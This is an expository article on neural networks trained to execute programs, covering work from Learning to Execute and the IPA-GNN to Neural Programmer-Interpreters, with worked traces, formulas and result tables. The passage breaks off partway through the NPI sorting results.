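# Learned execution of programs by neural networks: from Neural Programmer-Interpreters to trace prediction for Python code

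## What it means for a neural network to execute a program

Learned program execution is the branch of machine learning in which researchers train neural networks to run code. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights from examples, in this case drawn from programs, so nobody has to write the rules by hand. One network may learn to sort a list by swapping two elements at a time, while another reads a few lines of Python code and predicts the value they would return. Research in the present style dates from about 2014 and has since moved from small purpose-built networks to large language models.

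Executing a program requires higher accuracy than most machine learning tasks. A photo classifier that labels 99 of 100 pictures correctly is useful, but a program has one correct output for each input, and an early error usually carries through to the end. If a network gets each step right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a 1,000-step run without error only about 37% of the time.

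### What an interpreter does

An interpreter is the ordinary software that runs Python and similar languages. It holds the program's *state*, meaning the values the program has at a given moment, and it keeps track of which instruction comes next. It fetches that instruction, carries it out, updates the state and moves on. Usually it moves to the following line, but a loop or an "if" can send it elsewhere. This short program adds up the numbers 3, 2 and 1:

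```
total = 0
n = 3
while n > 0:
    total = total + n
    n = n - 1
```

| Step | What runs | total | n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The two lines before the loop | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | First pass through the loop | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | Second pass | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | Third pass, after which n is 0 and the loop ends | 6 | 0 |

The table is an *execution trace*, an ordered record of the program's steps and the state at each one. A finer trace would have twelve entries, one for each time the interpreter visits a line. Each row depends only on the code and the row above it, so someone with the code and only row 3 can work out row 4. The number of rows depends on the input, and if the 3 were 1,000,000, the same five lines would produce a million passes through the loop.

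### What the network learns from

*Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen et al., 2021) distinguishes two problems that are both called learning a program. In *program induction*, the network learns to act as a single program f from input-output pairs (x, f(x)), without seeing any source code. In *learning to execute*, the network learns to act as an interpreter from triples (π, x, f(x)), where π is the source code of a program that computes f, and the program changes from one example to the next.

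A network that learns a program by induction produces outputs without writing the program down, so correct answers leave doubt about whether it has learned the rule. *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis* (Kant, 2018) illustrates this with an example in which Alice shows Bob the pairs (3, 9), (5, 25) and (9, 81), then asks for the value at 10. Bob answers 100, but Alice still cannot tell whether he has the rule or an approximation that will fail on some number she has not tried. If Bob wrote down x², which would be program *synthesis*, she could check the formula itself.

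The other choice is how much of the program's run to include in the training data. Under *input-output supervision*, the network is trained only on inputs paired with final outputs. *Trace supervision* adds the intermediate steps, such as every comparison and swap in a sort. *Neural Programmer-Interpreters* (Reed and de Freitas, 2015), which presents a recurrent controller with a memory of programs, describes this as a choice between a huge number of weak labels and a small number of rich ones.

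Training on intermediate states as well as final answers can greatly reduce the number of examples a network needs. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect on parity, the task of telling whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The state is a single bit that flips at every 1. When a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, saw only the final answers, it needed 364 examples to learn ten-bit strings and never learned strings of 20 or 30 bits. When the training text also included the running result after each bit, it needed 16 examples for ten-bit strings and 20 examples for 30-bit strings.

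Traces are easy to collect for Python code, because a recorder can log a real run. For other tasks, someone must already know a procedure and write a program that emits its steps. Kant calls this a significant hurdle when nobody knows how to do the task efficiently, and adds that a trace ties the network to one procedure and rules out shortcuts it might otherwise have found. Traces also grow with running time, so a short function can have a very long trace.

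Under either kind of supervision, the order of the examples can determine whether training works. *Curriculum learning* means ordering or weighting examples by difficulty, usually from easy to hard. Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, moved their network from 6-digit to 7-digit numbers only once it got, say, 90% of the 6-digit problems entirely right. A fifth of the training batches used a random length regardless. Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, found that a mid-sized version of the same network failed to learn decimal multiplication directly but succeeded when trained in base 2, then base 4, then base 10.

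### Recurrent networks and transformers

A *recurrent* network reads its input one item at a time and keeps a *hidden state*, a fixed-length list of numbers. At each item it computes a new hidden state from the item and the old hidden state, using the same weights every time, so it can process a sequence of any length. In the simplest versions the influence of an early item tends to fade away or blow up as the updates accumulate. The *LSTM* (long short-term memory), a recurrent network from 1997 and the workhorse of the early systems in this field, eases that problem with gates. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, reduce the idea to one equation:

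x(t+1) = x(t) + g(context) · i(t)

The memory cell x keeps its old value and adds the new input i, scaled by a gate g that the network computes from the context. The hidden state therefore works roughly like an interpreter's state, except that it has a fixed size and holds approximate numbers that can't simply be read as variables.

A *transformer* processes text as *tokens*, short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a digit. The tokens pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called *attention* updates each token with information from the tokens before it, and another step transforms each token separately. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process on the longer text.

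As Ebrahimi and colleagues point out, a transformer can recompute whatever it needs from the whole text at every step, so it doesn't have to keep a running state. A recurrent network has only its hidden state and must update it as it goes, which seems to suit it to step-by-step tasks. Their LSTM learned 30-bit parity from final answers alone, with 309 examples, while the transformer failed. However, transformers are much more efficient to train, and they are what language models use.

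### The trouble with a fixed number of layers

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it does about the same amount of sequential work to produce an answer whether the loop in its input runs three times or three million. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) estimates the limit on this work for Google's Gemma 3 models. It gives an upper bound on the longest chain of elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, that one pass through the network can contain. The bound is 4,490 for the smallest model and 11,662 for the largest, at the longest input each accepts. For the smallest it is 4,370 + 8 log₂T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the input adds eight operations to the bound. One program step probably takes many such operations.

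A recurrent network does better because its chain of operations lengthens with every item it reads, but it still stops when the input ends. Price and colleagues note that a network must be able to run as many steps as the algorithm needs, and in long multiplication the number of steps grows faster than the length of the input.

A transformer can get around this limit by writing intermediate results into its output and reading them back, since each new token brings another pass through the layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that, without written steps, a transformer with a constant number of layers and constant numerical precision can solve only problems in AC⁰, the class solvable by logic circuits of constant depth and polynomial size. This class excludes parity. With T written steps, such a transformer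 can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve. This is the theoretical case for having a language model write out a Python run line by line, as Nye and colleagues did, instead of using *direct prediction*, where the model must give the final output at once.

Training may fail to find suitable weights even when a proof shows that they exist. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared seven theories of what transformers can compute in one pass with the behaviour of trained models. Predictions that a task is hard held up much better than predictions that a task is easy. Small transformers could not fit their training data on parity, which some of the theories class as easy. The researchers suspect that the cause is the optimisation process more than any limit on what the architecture can represent.

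### Length generalisation

*Length generalisation* is correct behaviour on inputs longer than any in the training data. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) gives the usual formal version, in which a model is trained on inputs of length up to L and tested on longer ones. Length generalisation became the standard test because an algorithm such as long addition works for numbers of any size, while patterns that happen to work for 20 digits need not work for 40.

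Networks that are equally accurate at the training length can use different algorithms, some of which fail on longer inputs. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers, and all reached perfect accuracy. When they disabled the attention step in the second layer, some models still sorted perfectly and others dropped to zero accuracy, depending only on the random weights at the start of training. Only the models that relied on both layers also sorted much longer lists almost without error.

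The cause was the spacing of the numbers. Sixteen numbers from a large range seldom include consecutive values, but longer lists from the same range have smaller gaps, and a list containing the whole range has none. The models that sorted with one attention layer failed on a shuffled run of consecutive numbers even when the list was short, so testing on longer lists exposed a fault they already had. More layers do not always help, though, as one-layer solutions generalised better when the task was to find the smallest number.

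Passing the test is not conclusive either. Price and colleagues studied networks that could add random numbers much longer than those in training, with over 99% accuracy. The networks failed when a carry had to travel across many digits. With random binary inputs, a carry travels k places with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so random tests will almost never include one longer than about 20 places. Another network multiplied numbers of up to 100 digits almost perfectly and got 2 × 2 right, but could fail on 2 × 2 when each 2 had a long row of zeros in front of it. Good tests therefore need unusual inputs as well as long ones.

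Length generalisation is hard for transformers. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested whether data of one length help a model learn another. On a modular addition task, they compared the number of examples one model needed to learn all lengths from 2 to 10 together with the total that separate models needed to learn each length. For a transformer that wrote out its intermediate sums, joint training took about three and a half times as many examples as all the separate models combined. Recurrent networks, with the supervision that suited them best, needed far fewer for joint training. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022) found that models of up to 100 billion weights failed to generalise in length after further training, even when that training included written steps, although a few worked examples in the prompt helped greatly. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*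 (2026) proves that no learning algorithm can guarantee a length-generalising transformer in the general case.

### Networks with an external memory

The first prominent attempts to pass this test trained networks on input-output pairs and changed the architecture. In the Neural Turing Machine, built by Graves and colleagues, a *controller* network chooses each action and reads and writes a separate table of numbers. Each read is a weighted average over all the rows, r = Σ w(i)M(i), which keeps the system smooth enough for ordinary training. Trained to copy sequences of up to 20 items, it copied 50 with very few mistakes and 120 with a few more, while a plain LSTM broke down soon after 20. The Neural GPU of Kaiser and Sutskever applies the same small set of operations to a grid of numbers n times for an input of length n. After training on binary numbers of up to 20 bits, it added and multiplied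 2,000-bit numbers with no errors in the tests, though usually only a few of 729 training runs reached that length. The Differentiable Neural Computer added records of which memory rows were free and in what order the controller had filled them. After training on random graphs, it planned routes on the London Underground (Wayne and Graves, *Differentiable neural computers*, 2016). According to the short history in *Modular Neural Computer* (2026), later work shifted towards networks that execute an algorithm's steps explicitly.

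### Why imitate an exact interpreter

When a program can run, running it takes less computation than imitating it with a neural network and always gives the correct result. A learned substitute can be useful when the input is a photograph or messy text, because an interpreter needs clean symbols. Price and colleagues cite the ability to handle such input as a main advantage of neural networks over methods that search for source code. Reed and de Freitas tested this on images with a network that moved a camera step by step around a rendered car until it faced the car's front.

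Some code cannot run at all, or cannot run where someone needs to know what it does, because it is a fragment, a library is missing, or running it would be unsafe. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) lists reasoning about code without a live execution environment as one use of Code World Model, a 2025 language model trained partly on recorded Python runs.

The strongest reason to measure how well language models predict execution is that it tests their understanding of code, which matters even when nobody needs the program's output. Nye and colleagues noted that a large model of 2021 could solve a programming problem and still fail to predict what a correct solution would output. They took this as a sign that the model did not accurately represent the meaning of the code it wrote, and expected networks that did to be better at writing and analysing programs. *Evaluating Exact Output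 and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) tests whether a model can determine a program's behaviour without delegating the computation. The model must predict the program's state at two points during execution as well as its final output.

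## Predicting a program's output from its source code, without traces

The easiest training data to produce for learning to execute programs is the text of a program paired with the value it prints. Researchers can make these pairs in bulk by generating programs and running them, without recording the steps. In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) trained an ordinary LSTM on such pairs. The network had no external memory, so it had to keep every variable in its hidden state.

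### Reading code one character at a time

The programs use Python syntax and end in a print statement whose output is a whole number. The generator could combine addition, subtraction, multiplication, variable assignments, if-statements and for-loops, but it never put one loop inside another. A program of this kind, which prints 6835, might look like this:

```
k = 2150
for x in range(6):
    k += 310
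m = k - 1200
print(m + 4025)
```

The LSTM read the program one character at a time, then wrote the numeric answer the same way, ending it with a dot. It began training with no information that "+" means addition or that 7 follows 6. Replacing each character with its own arbitrary symbol throughout the data would have left the learning problem unchanged.

An LSTM reads the program text once with a hidden state of fixed size, so it suits only programs that can be evaluated in a single left-to-right pass with constant memory. Multiplying two long numbers takes more computation than that, and so can nested loops. Zaremba and Sutskever therefore drew one factor of each product, and the number of iterations of each loop, from the small range between 1 and 4 × *length*.

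*Length* is the number of digits in the program's integers, which the generator drew uniformly between 1 and 10^length. *Nesting* is the number of times the generator combined operations. A program of length 6 and nesting 1 might subtract one six-digit number from another. At nesting 3, a program might use an if-expression to choose between two such numbers and then multiply the result.

The LSTM had two layers of 400 cells and about 2.5 million weights. It chose each output character from 12 symbols, so random guessing would be right about 8.3% of the time. Always answering "1", the most common symbol, would be right about 12.7% of the time.

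### Four curricula

The LSTM was hard to train on difficult programs, so Zaremba and Sutskever compared four ways of choosing training examples. The baseline drew every program at the target length and nesting. The naive curriculum started with one-digit numbers and nesting 1, and added a digit whenever progress stopped. When it reached the target length, it went back to one digit and raised the nesting by one. The mixed strategy picked a random length and nesting, up to the target, for every example. The combined strategy took each example from either the naive curriculum or the mixed strategy.

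On program evaluation, the combined strategy beat the baseline at every setting, while the naive curriculum sometimes did worse than no curriculum. On the simpler task of adding two numbers with the same number of digits, the combined strategy reached 99% accuracy on nine-digit numbers, far higher than the naive curriculum's accuracy.

Zaremba and Sutskever suggested that a network trained only on five-digit numbers spreads those digits over its whole hidden state, because nothing in its training encourages it to leave part of that state free. To handle six-digit numbers, it then has to reorganise its storage, which may be hard to do through small changes to the weights. Including hard examples from the start would prevent this problem. They did not test this explanation directly, though Kaiser and Sutskever later used a similar method when they mixed random lengths into the Neural GPU's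 training.

Results on a separate task, in which the LSTM had to repeat up to 65 digits from memory, also suggested that storage was a bottleneck. The network did best when it received the digits twice and in reverse order. The second copy adds no information, but it gives the network another chance to store digits it missed the first time.

### What the 99% measures

Zaremba and Sutskever scored the network by the share of characters it got right, and they used *teacher forcing* during the test. Before the network predicted each character, they gave it the correct earlier characters instead of its own predictions. For `print((5997-738))`, the answer is 5259 and the combined-strategy network produced 5229. Counting the closing dot, four of the five characters are right, so this wrong answer scores 80%. For a program that prints 10017, the mixed-strategy network produced "-000..", which makes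 sense only as six separate guesses, each made after the correct preceding characters.

Teacher forcing doesn't change the number of fully correct answers, because a network that makes no mistakes sees the same digits either way. It raises the character score by stopping one mistake from spoiling the digits after it. In 3996 + 6005 = 10001, a carry travels from the last column to the front, and a network that misses it begins its answer with a 9. Once the tester supplies the correct 1, the network can infer that the carry reached the front, and the zeros that follow become easy.

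A network that predicted each character with 99% accuracy would get about 90% of nine-digit sums entirely right if its errors were independent. The printed samples are consistent with high accuracy on addition, since the combined-strategy network trained on sums got all ten of its eight-digit examples right.

The samples for full programs look much weaker. Zaremba and Sutskever show twenty samples with six-digit numbers and nesting of 1 or 2, and the combined-strategy network answered six correctly. In all six, the answer was already in the source code, either as a bare number to print or as one arm of an if-expression, and the network picked the correct arm each time. When it had to compute a new number, it seemed to estimate the result rather than execute the program, usually getting the size and leading digits right but the rest wrong. For 929067 − 75246, it gave 853009 instead of 853821.

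Zaremba and Sutskever raised the same doubt, noting that a network could score well on addition by summing each column and ignoring carries, or by memorising all sums of two-digit numbers and working in blocks. They did not know how far their network relied on such methods. Their training and test programs came from the same distribution, so the experiment did not test length generalisation.

Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) later reran the tasks in *Universal Transformers*, with integers of up to five digits and nesting of up to 2, and supplied no correct digits at test time. On programs, their LSTM got 53% of characters right but only 12% of whole answers. On addition, it got 83% of characters right but only 11% of whole answers. They trained without a curriculum, so the 2014 network would have scored differently. An ordinary transformer answered 29% of programs correctly, and a Universal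 Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly instead of using a stack of different layers, answered 63%.

An LSTM could learn addition with suitable training. In *Relational recurrent neural networks* (2018), an LSTM predicted 99.8% of characters correctly on addition in its best test batch, but 66.1% on full programs. A recurrent network with several interacting memory slots reached 79.0% on full programs.

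### A network with an instruction pointer

An LSTM that reads code from top to bottom reads each line once, while an interpreter skips some lines and repeats others. Bieber, Sutton and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Execute Programs with Instruction Pointer Attention Graph Neural Networks*, built the interpreter's behaviour into a network but trained it only on final outputs.

The Instruction Pointer Attention Graph Neural Network (IPA-GNN) works on the program's *control flow graph*, which has one node per line and an arrow from each line to every line that could run next. Standard software can build this graph without running the program. Like other *graph neural networks*, the IPA-GNN keeps a hidden state at every node and updates the states step by step by passing messages along the arrows. It adds a counterpart to the interpreter's *instruction pointer*, which marks the line about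 to run.

An ordinary pointer sits on exactly one line, which makes training difficult. Training makes small changes to the weights and follows their effect on the answer, but a small change has no effect on an all-or-nothing choice of branch until it flips the choice. The IPA-GNN therefore uses a soft pointer p(t, n), the probability that the program is at line n after t steps. Each line also has its own hidden state h(t, n), which represents the program's values if it has reached that line. At the start, all the probability is on the first line and every hidden state is zero.

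Each step then applies four formulas:

- Run each line: a(t, n) = RNN(h(t−1, n), Embed(line n))
- Choose a branch: b(t, n, n₁), b(t, n, n₂) = softmax(Dense(a(t, n)))
- Move the pointer: p(t, n) = Σ p(t−1, n′) · b(t, n′, n)
- Merge the states: h(t, n) = Σ p(t−1, n′) · b(t, n′, n) · a(t, n′)

RNN is a two-layer LSTM, and Embed turns the text of a line into a list of numbers. The RNN's output, a(t, n), is a proposed new state. Dense is a learned layer that scores each of the two possible next lines, and softmax converts the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. If a line has only one successor, b = 1. Both sums run over the lines n′ that can come directly before n. Bieber and colleagues print a(t, n) in the last formula, but their explanation requires a(t, n′), because it says that each line passes its own proposed state to its successors.

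A short program with one if-statement shows the formulas at work:

```
0   v0 = 12
1   if v0 % 10 < 3:
2       v0 += 4
    else:
3       v0 -= 1
    exit
```

The remainder of 12 divided by 10 is 2, so the test succeeds and the correct result is 16. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that a hidden state is a single number holding v0 and that the RNN carries out every line exactly. Suppose also that, at line 1, the network assigns 0.9 to the true branch and 0.1 to the false branch.

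| Step | Pointer on lines 0, 1, 2, 3, exit | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | all zero |
| 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | line 1: 12 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0.9, 0.1, 0 | line 2: 0.9 × 12 = 10.8; line 3: 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | exit: 0.9 × 14.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 13.34 |

In step 3, line 2 adds 4 to 10.8 and line 3 subtracts 1 from 1.2. The exit line receives a blend of the two results, which neither branch would produce on its own. With shares of 1 and 0, the same formulas would give 12, then 12, then 16, as an interpreter would. The real hidden states are lists of 200 or 300 learned numbers, and later layers can compensate for some of the blending, so the toy version exaggerates the error. Still, it suggests why training would favour decisive branches, and Bieber and colleagues found that the trained network often made nearly all-or-nothing choices.

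After a set number of steps, the network converts the hidden state at the exit line into an answer. The number of steps depends on the program:

T = Σ 2^d(i) over all lines + Σ 2^d(i) over all while-loops,

where d(i) is the number of loops that contain line i. This gives enough steps to go through each loop twice. Most loops in the data run more often than that, so the network usually can't follow the real run to its end and must find a shorter way to the answer.

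### Tests on longer and incomplete programs

Bieber and colleagues generated programs that change one variable, v0, by adding, subtracting or multiplying by a single digit, inside any arrangement of if-statements and while-loops. The network had to predict the final value of v0 mod 1000. They trained on 5 million programs of at most 10 lines and tested on 4,500 programs of 20 to 100 lines. Unlike Zaremba and Sutskever, they counted only exact answers, as they confirmed in a reply to the NeurIPS reviewers. Random guessing would therefore score 0.1%.

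In a second task, they hid one line of each program, chosen at random from the lines that change v0, and the network still had to predict the output of the complete program. An interpreter can't run a program with a missing line. Software that searches for a program to fit given examples could use a network with this skill to judge which half-finished candidates are worth completing.

| Network | Complete programs | One line hidden |
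|---|---|---|
| IPA-GNN | 62.1% | 29.1% |
| Pointer kept, line-by-line execution replaced | 50.7% | 20.7% |
| Recurrent network reading lines in order | 32.0% | 11.5% |
| Execution kept, pointer replaced | 28.1% | 8.1% |
| Standard graph network (GGNN) | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Recurrent network given the true path | 66.4% | – |

The second and fourth rows are hybrids, in which Bieber and colleagues replaced one half of the IPA-GNN's design with its counterpart in the standard graph network. Replacing the pointer lowered accuracy on complete programs by 34 points, and replacing the execution step lowered it by 11. The pointer mattered most on long programs. On programs close to the training length, the recurrent network that reads lines in order did almost as well as the IPA-GNN.

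The network in the last row received the order in which the program's lines actually ran, in both training and testing. It still got about a third of the answers wrong, so a correct path is not enough to get the values right. At some program lengths, the IPA-GNN did better without this information.

The 29.1% on incomplete programs is harder to judge because the task has no perfect solution. The hidden line could be any of three operations with any of ten digits. The output is certain only when the missing line doesn't affect it, for instance because the line is in a branch that never runs.

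In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2020), one reviewer asked how realistic the generated programs were, and another found it strange to stop after three passes through the training data. Between submission and publication, the IPA-GNN's score on complete programs rose from 43.8% to 62.1%, so the exact figures probably depend a good deal on experimental details. The IPA-GNN scored higher than the trained baselines in both versions of the paper.

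### Predicting runtime errors in real programs

*Static Prediction of Runtime Errors by Learning to Execute Programs* (Bieber, Goel and colleagues, 2022) applies the same design to human-written Python, which is a harder test. The researchers ran 2.44 million programming contest submissions on one sample input each and recorded whether each one crashed and with what kind of error. The network had to predict this outcome from the source code, choosing among 25 kinds of error and "no error". Contest programs read external input, so the code alone often doesn't determine the outcome. The researchers therefore also tried giving the network the contest's written description of the input.

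They made two main changes to the network. First, a small transformer now encodes each line, because real lines vary far more than the generated ones. Second, the network makes a *raise decision* at each line before the branch decision. The raise decision sends a share of the pointer's probability to a special error node, or to the surrounding "except" block if the program has one, and the branch decision divides the rest among the branches. At the end, the probability on the exit node counts towards "no error" and the probability on the error node towards a crash. The network uses the hidden state at the error node to predict the kind of crash.

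About half of the test programs ran without error, so always predicting "no error" would be about 50% accurate. From the code alone, the new version was 68.7% accurate, against 66.1% for an LSTM and 63.6% for a transformer. Adding the input description at the top of the program raised the three scores to 71.6%, 68.1% and 67.3%. Feeding the description into every execution step raised the best score to 73.8%. These leads are modest, but larger than the variation the researchers saw between repeated training runs.

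The more surprising result concerned the location of the error. Nobody gave the network line numbers in training, but the raise decisions can serve as a prediction of where a program fails:

P(error at line n) = Σ p(t, n) · b(t, n, error), summed over all steps t.

When the network had the input description at every step, its top choice was the correct line in 68.8% of the crashing test programs. Transformers adapted to make a prediction for each line reached 48.9% at best. The network had evidently learned to use part of the program's structure without training on traces.

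The method does not yet cover ordinary software. The researchers excluded 682,220 submissions that call functions defined in their own code, as well as very long programs. The network has no call stack, which an interpreter uses to return to where it left off after running a function. The researchers also ran each program on only one sample input, so some programs labeled "no error" would crash on other inputs.

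### Right answers by other routes

A correct output is good evidence that a model executed a program step by step only if the model had no easier way to get it, and the generated programs of 2020 allow shortcuts. For example, they can contain the line `v0 *= 0`, which sets v0 to 0 whatever its earlier value, so earlier changes to v0 no longer matter. A model may therefore need to compute only a few steps of a 100-line program, which makes the test on longer programs somewhat easier than the line counts suggest.

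No part of the training ties the soft pointer to the path of a real run, so the network can learn useful shortcuts instead of following the program step by step. In one program that the network solved, the pointer went through a loop body once where the interpreter would have gone through it seven times. Bieber and colleagues regard this as a learned shortcut, which the limit on steps encourages.

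The error predictions have the same weakness. One contest program crashes with an IndexError because its loop reads past the end of a list. Given the input description, the network correctly predicted the error but attributed 63.3% of it to the line `res = 0`, which cannot cause an IndexError, and 0.1% to the line that did.

A network that predicts the correct output of longer programs may have executed them, or it may have used another method that happens to give the same output. The same uncertainty arose with the Neural GPU, and it applies to large language models that predict output directly. To settle it, a tester has to compare the network's intermediate values with those of a real run, which requires a trace for the test even if the network never saw one in training.

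## The Neural Programmer-Interpreter: a recurrent controller with a memory of programs

Recorded runs can be used to train a network as well as to test one. Reed and de Freitas trained a network, the Neural Programmer-Interpreter (NPI), on complete traces of long addition, bubble sort and a camera-steering task. NPI never receives source code, so this is program induction. It stores each program as an *embedding*, a learned list of numbers, and runs it by choosing one small action or one subprogram at a time. Unlike the IPA-GNN, NPI has a call stack, so one program can call another and then resume. The paper won a Best Paper Award at ICLR 2016, a leading machine learning conference.

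### A shared core and a table of programs

NPI works on an *environment*, an external workspace that it can change only through a fixed set of actions. For addition, the environment is a grid of digits, or *scratchpad*, with four pointers. For sorting, it is an array of numbers. The network has three parts that learn:

- An *encoder* turns the visible part of the environment into a list of numbers of fixed length. Each kind of environment needs its own encoder.
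- The *core* is the controller, an LSTM with two layers of 256 cells. All programs run on the same core with the same weights.
- The *program memory* consists of two tables with one row per program. One table holds the embeddings, and the other holds shorter *keys* that identify the programs.

The core receives the encoded environment and the embedding of the running program. Depending on that embedding, the same weights produce pointer moves for a program that shifts pointers or the steps for carrying for a program that records a carry.

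Five formulas describe one step:

1. Encode the environment: s(t) = f_enc(e(t), a(t))
2. Update the core: h(t) = f_lstm(s(t), p(t), h(t−1))
3. Produce three outputs: r(t) = f_end(h(t)) for stopping, k(t) = f_prog(h(t)) for the next call, and a(t+1) = f_arg(h(t)) for its arguments
4. Look up the next program: i* = argmax over i of M_key[i] · k(t), then p(t+1) = M_prog[i*]
5. Change the environment: e(t+1) ~ f_env(e(t), p(t), a(t))

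Here e(t) is what the network reads from the environment, a(t) holds the arguments of the current program, p(t) is the program's embedding and h(t) is the hidden state. The output r(t) is the probability that the current program should stop. The output k(t) is a key for the program to call next, and a(t+1) holds its arguments, which were always three integers in these experiments. The ~ in the last formula allows for an environment that responds partly at random.

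The fourth formula compares the key k(t) with every row of the key table and picks the row with the highest score. Suppose the keys are two numbers long, with (1, 0) for one program, (0, 1) for another and (−1, 0) for a third. If the core outputs (0.9, 0.2), the scores are 0.9, 0.2 and −0.9, and NPI calls the program with key (1, 0). Real keys are longer, but they can be much shorter than embeddings, because a key only has to identify a program while an embedding has to determine everything the program does.

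Only one program, ACT, changes the environment, and it never calls another program. Its arguments specify the action, such as writing a 1 in the output row. The fifth formula therefore matters only while ACT is running.

### Calling and returning

Reed and de Freitas combine these formulas in a short procedure that calls itself. In simplified notation, it runs program number i with arguments a as follows:

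```
run(i, a):
    h = 0,  r = 0,  p = M_prog[i]
    while r < 0.5:
        s = f_enc(e, a)
        h = f_lstm(s, p, h)
        r = f_end(h),  k = f_prog(h),  a2 = f_arg(h)
        i2 = the row of M_key that best matches k
        if i is ACT:  e = f_env(e, p, a)
        otherwise:    run(i2, a2)
```

Each call to `run` has its own h and p, but all calls share the environment e. When a program calls a subprogram, the subprogram starts with a hidden state of zeros, while the caller's hidden state and embedding stay on the call stack. When the subprogram's stop probability reaches 0.5, the subprogram ends and the caller continues with its old hidden state. The controller outputs the stop probability in the same step as a program's last call, so the program ends as soon as that call returns.

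Li, Tarlow and colleagues (2017) restate the procedure in *Neural Program Lattices* using an explicit stack and three moves. PUSH stores the caller and starts a subprogram, OP performs an elementary action, and POP returns to the caller. They consider this essentially the same model as the original.

A subprogram returns nothing directly to its caller. NPI discards the subprogram's hidden state when it ends, so any result the caller needs must be in the environment. The state of an NPI computation therefore consists of the data in the grid or array and the stack of hidden states, which holds the position within each unfinished program.

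### Adding 96 and 125

The addition scratchpad has four rows: the two input numbers, the carries and the output. One pointer moves along each row, and all four start in the rightmost column. The encoder receives only the three arguments and the four cells under the pointers, so the network never receives the whole sum at once.

Reed and de Freitas print the trace that their trained network produced for 96 + 125. The main program, ADD, alternates between two subprograms. ADD1 adds the digits of one column, and LSHIFT moves the pointers one column to the left. If the column's sum is 10 or more, ADD1 calls a further subprogram, CARRY. The first column produces these calls, with each level of indentation marking a subprogram:

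```
ADD
    ADD1
        write 1 in the output row
        CARRY
            move the carry pointer left
            write 1 in the carry row
            move the carry pointer right
    LSHIFT
        move the first input pointer left
        move the second input pointer left
        move the carry pointer left
        move the output pointer left
```

The input digits are 6 and 5, which add up to 11, so ADD1 writes a 1 and CARRY leaves a 1 above the next column. ADD then repeats the cycle:

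| Column | Input digits | Carry | Sum | Written in the output row | Does ADD1 call CARRY? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 6 and 5 | none | 11 | 1 | yes |
| Middle | 9 and 2 | 1 | 12 | 2 | yes |
| Left | blank and 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | no |

The output row now contains 221. The run takes 21 elementary actions, eight for each column with a carry and five for the last column.

While CARRY runs in the first column, the call stack holds the hidden states of ADD and ADD1. The carry cells in the right and middle columns are both empty at this point, so the four visible cells are the same before and after the carry pointer moves left. The core therefore needs its hidden state to determine whether to move the pointer or write the 1. The hidden state does not have to hold the carry from one column to the next, because the carry is on the grid.

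### Training on traces

Each step of a training trace pairs an input with a target. The input is the visible environment, the running program and its arguments. The target is the next program to call, the arguments for that call and whether the current program should stop. For example, when ADD1 is running and the digits under the pointers are 6 and 5, the target is to call ACT with arguments that mean "write 1 in the output row" and not to stop yet.

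Training adjusts the weights, the keys and the embeddings to make the recorded targets as probable as possible. For a trace of T steps, it maximises

Σ [ log P_prog(t) + log P_arg(t) + log P_end(t) ], summed over t = 1 to T,

where P_prog(t) is the probability that the network gives to the correct next program at step t, P_arg(t) is the probability it gives to the correct arguments, and P_end(t) is the probability it gives to the correct stop signal. The network computes all three from the hidden state h(t). Training uses teacher forcing, but in the tests NPI follows its own choices, so one wrong pointer move changes everything it reads afterwards.

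Reed and de Freitas chose the training examples with an *adaptive curriculum*. Every 1,000 training steps, they estimated the network's average error on each program. They then sampled programs with a softmax over these errors, so the probability of choosing program j was proportional to exp(error(j) / temperature). A lower temperature concentrates training more on the programs with the highest error. This worked much better than the best schedule they had designed by hand.

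The division into subprograms also makes training more efficient. Since every call starts with a blank hidden state, a long trace splits into many short sequences that can be used separately for training. Bubble sort sweeps through an array repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. In the version NPI learned, for example, a program called BUBBLE makes one sweep, RESET moves the pointers back to the start, and the main program, BUBBLESORT, alternates between the two. A further pointer advances by one after each sweep so that the program stops at the right time.

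The trace for the array 9, 2, 5 contains three sweeps with ten pointer moves each, plus two swaps in the first sweep. For n numbers, the same pattern takes n(4n − 2) moves plus the swaps, which is at least 1,560 actions for 20 numbers. Training a recurrent network requires keeping its hidden state at every step of a sequence, so a network without subprograms would have to keep at least 1,560 states at once. With subprograms, the longest sequence is BUBBLESORT's own, which has about 40 calls.

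### Sorting, and losing count

Reed and de Freitas trained NPI to sort arrays of single-digit numbers, using 64 traces for each array length from 2 to 20, or 1,216 in all. NPI could then sort arrays of up to about 60 numbers. They compared it with a *sequence-to-sequence* LSTM of the same size, which read the unsorted array and wrote out the sorted one. The LSTM failed on arrays longer than 25.

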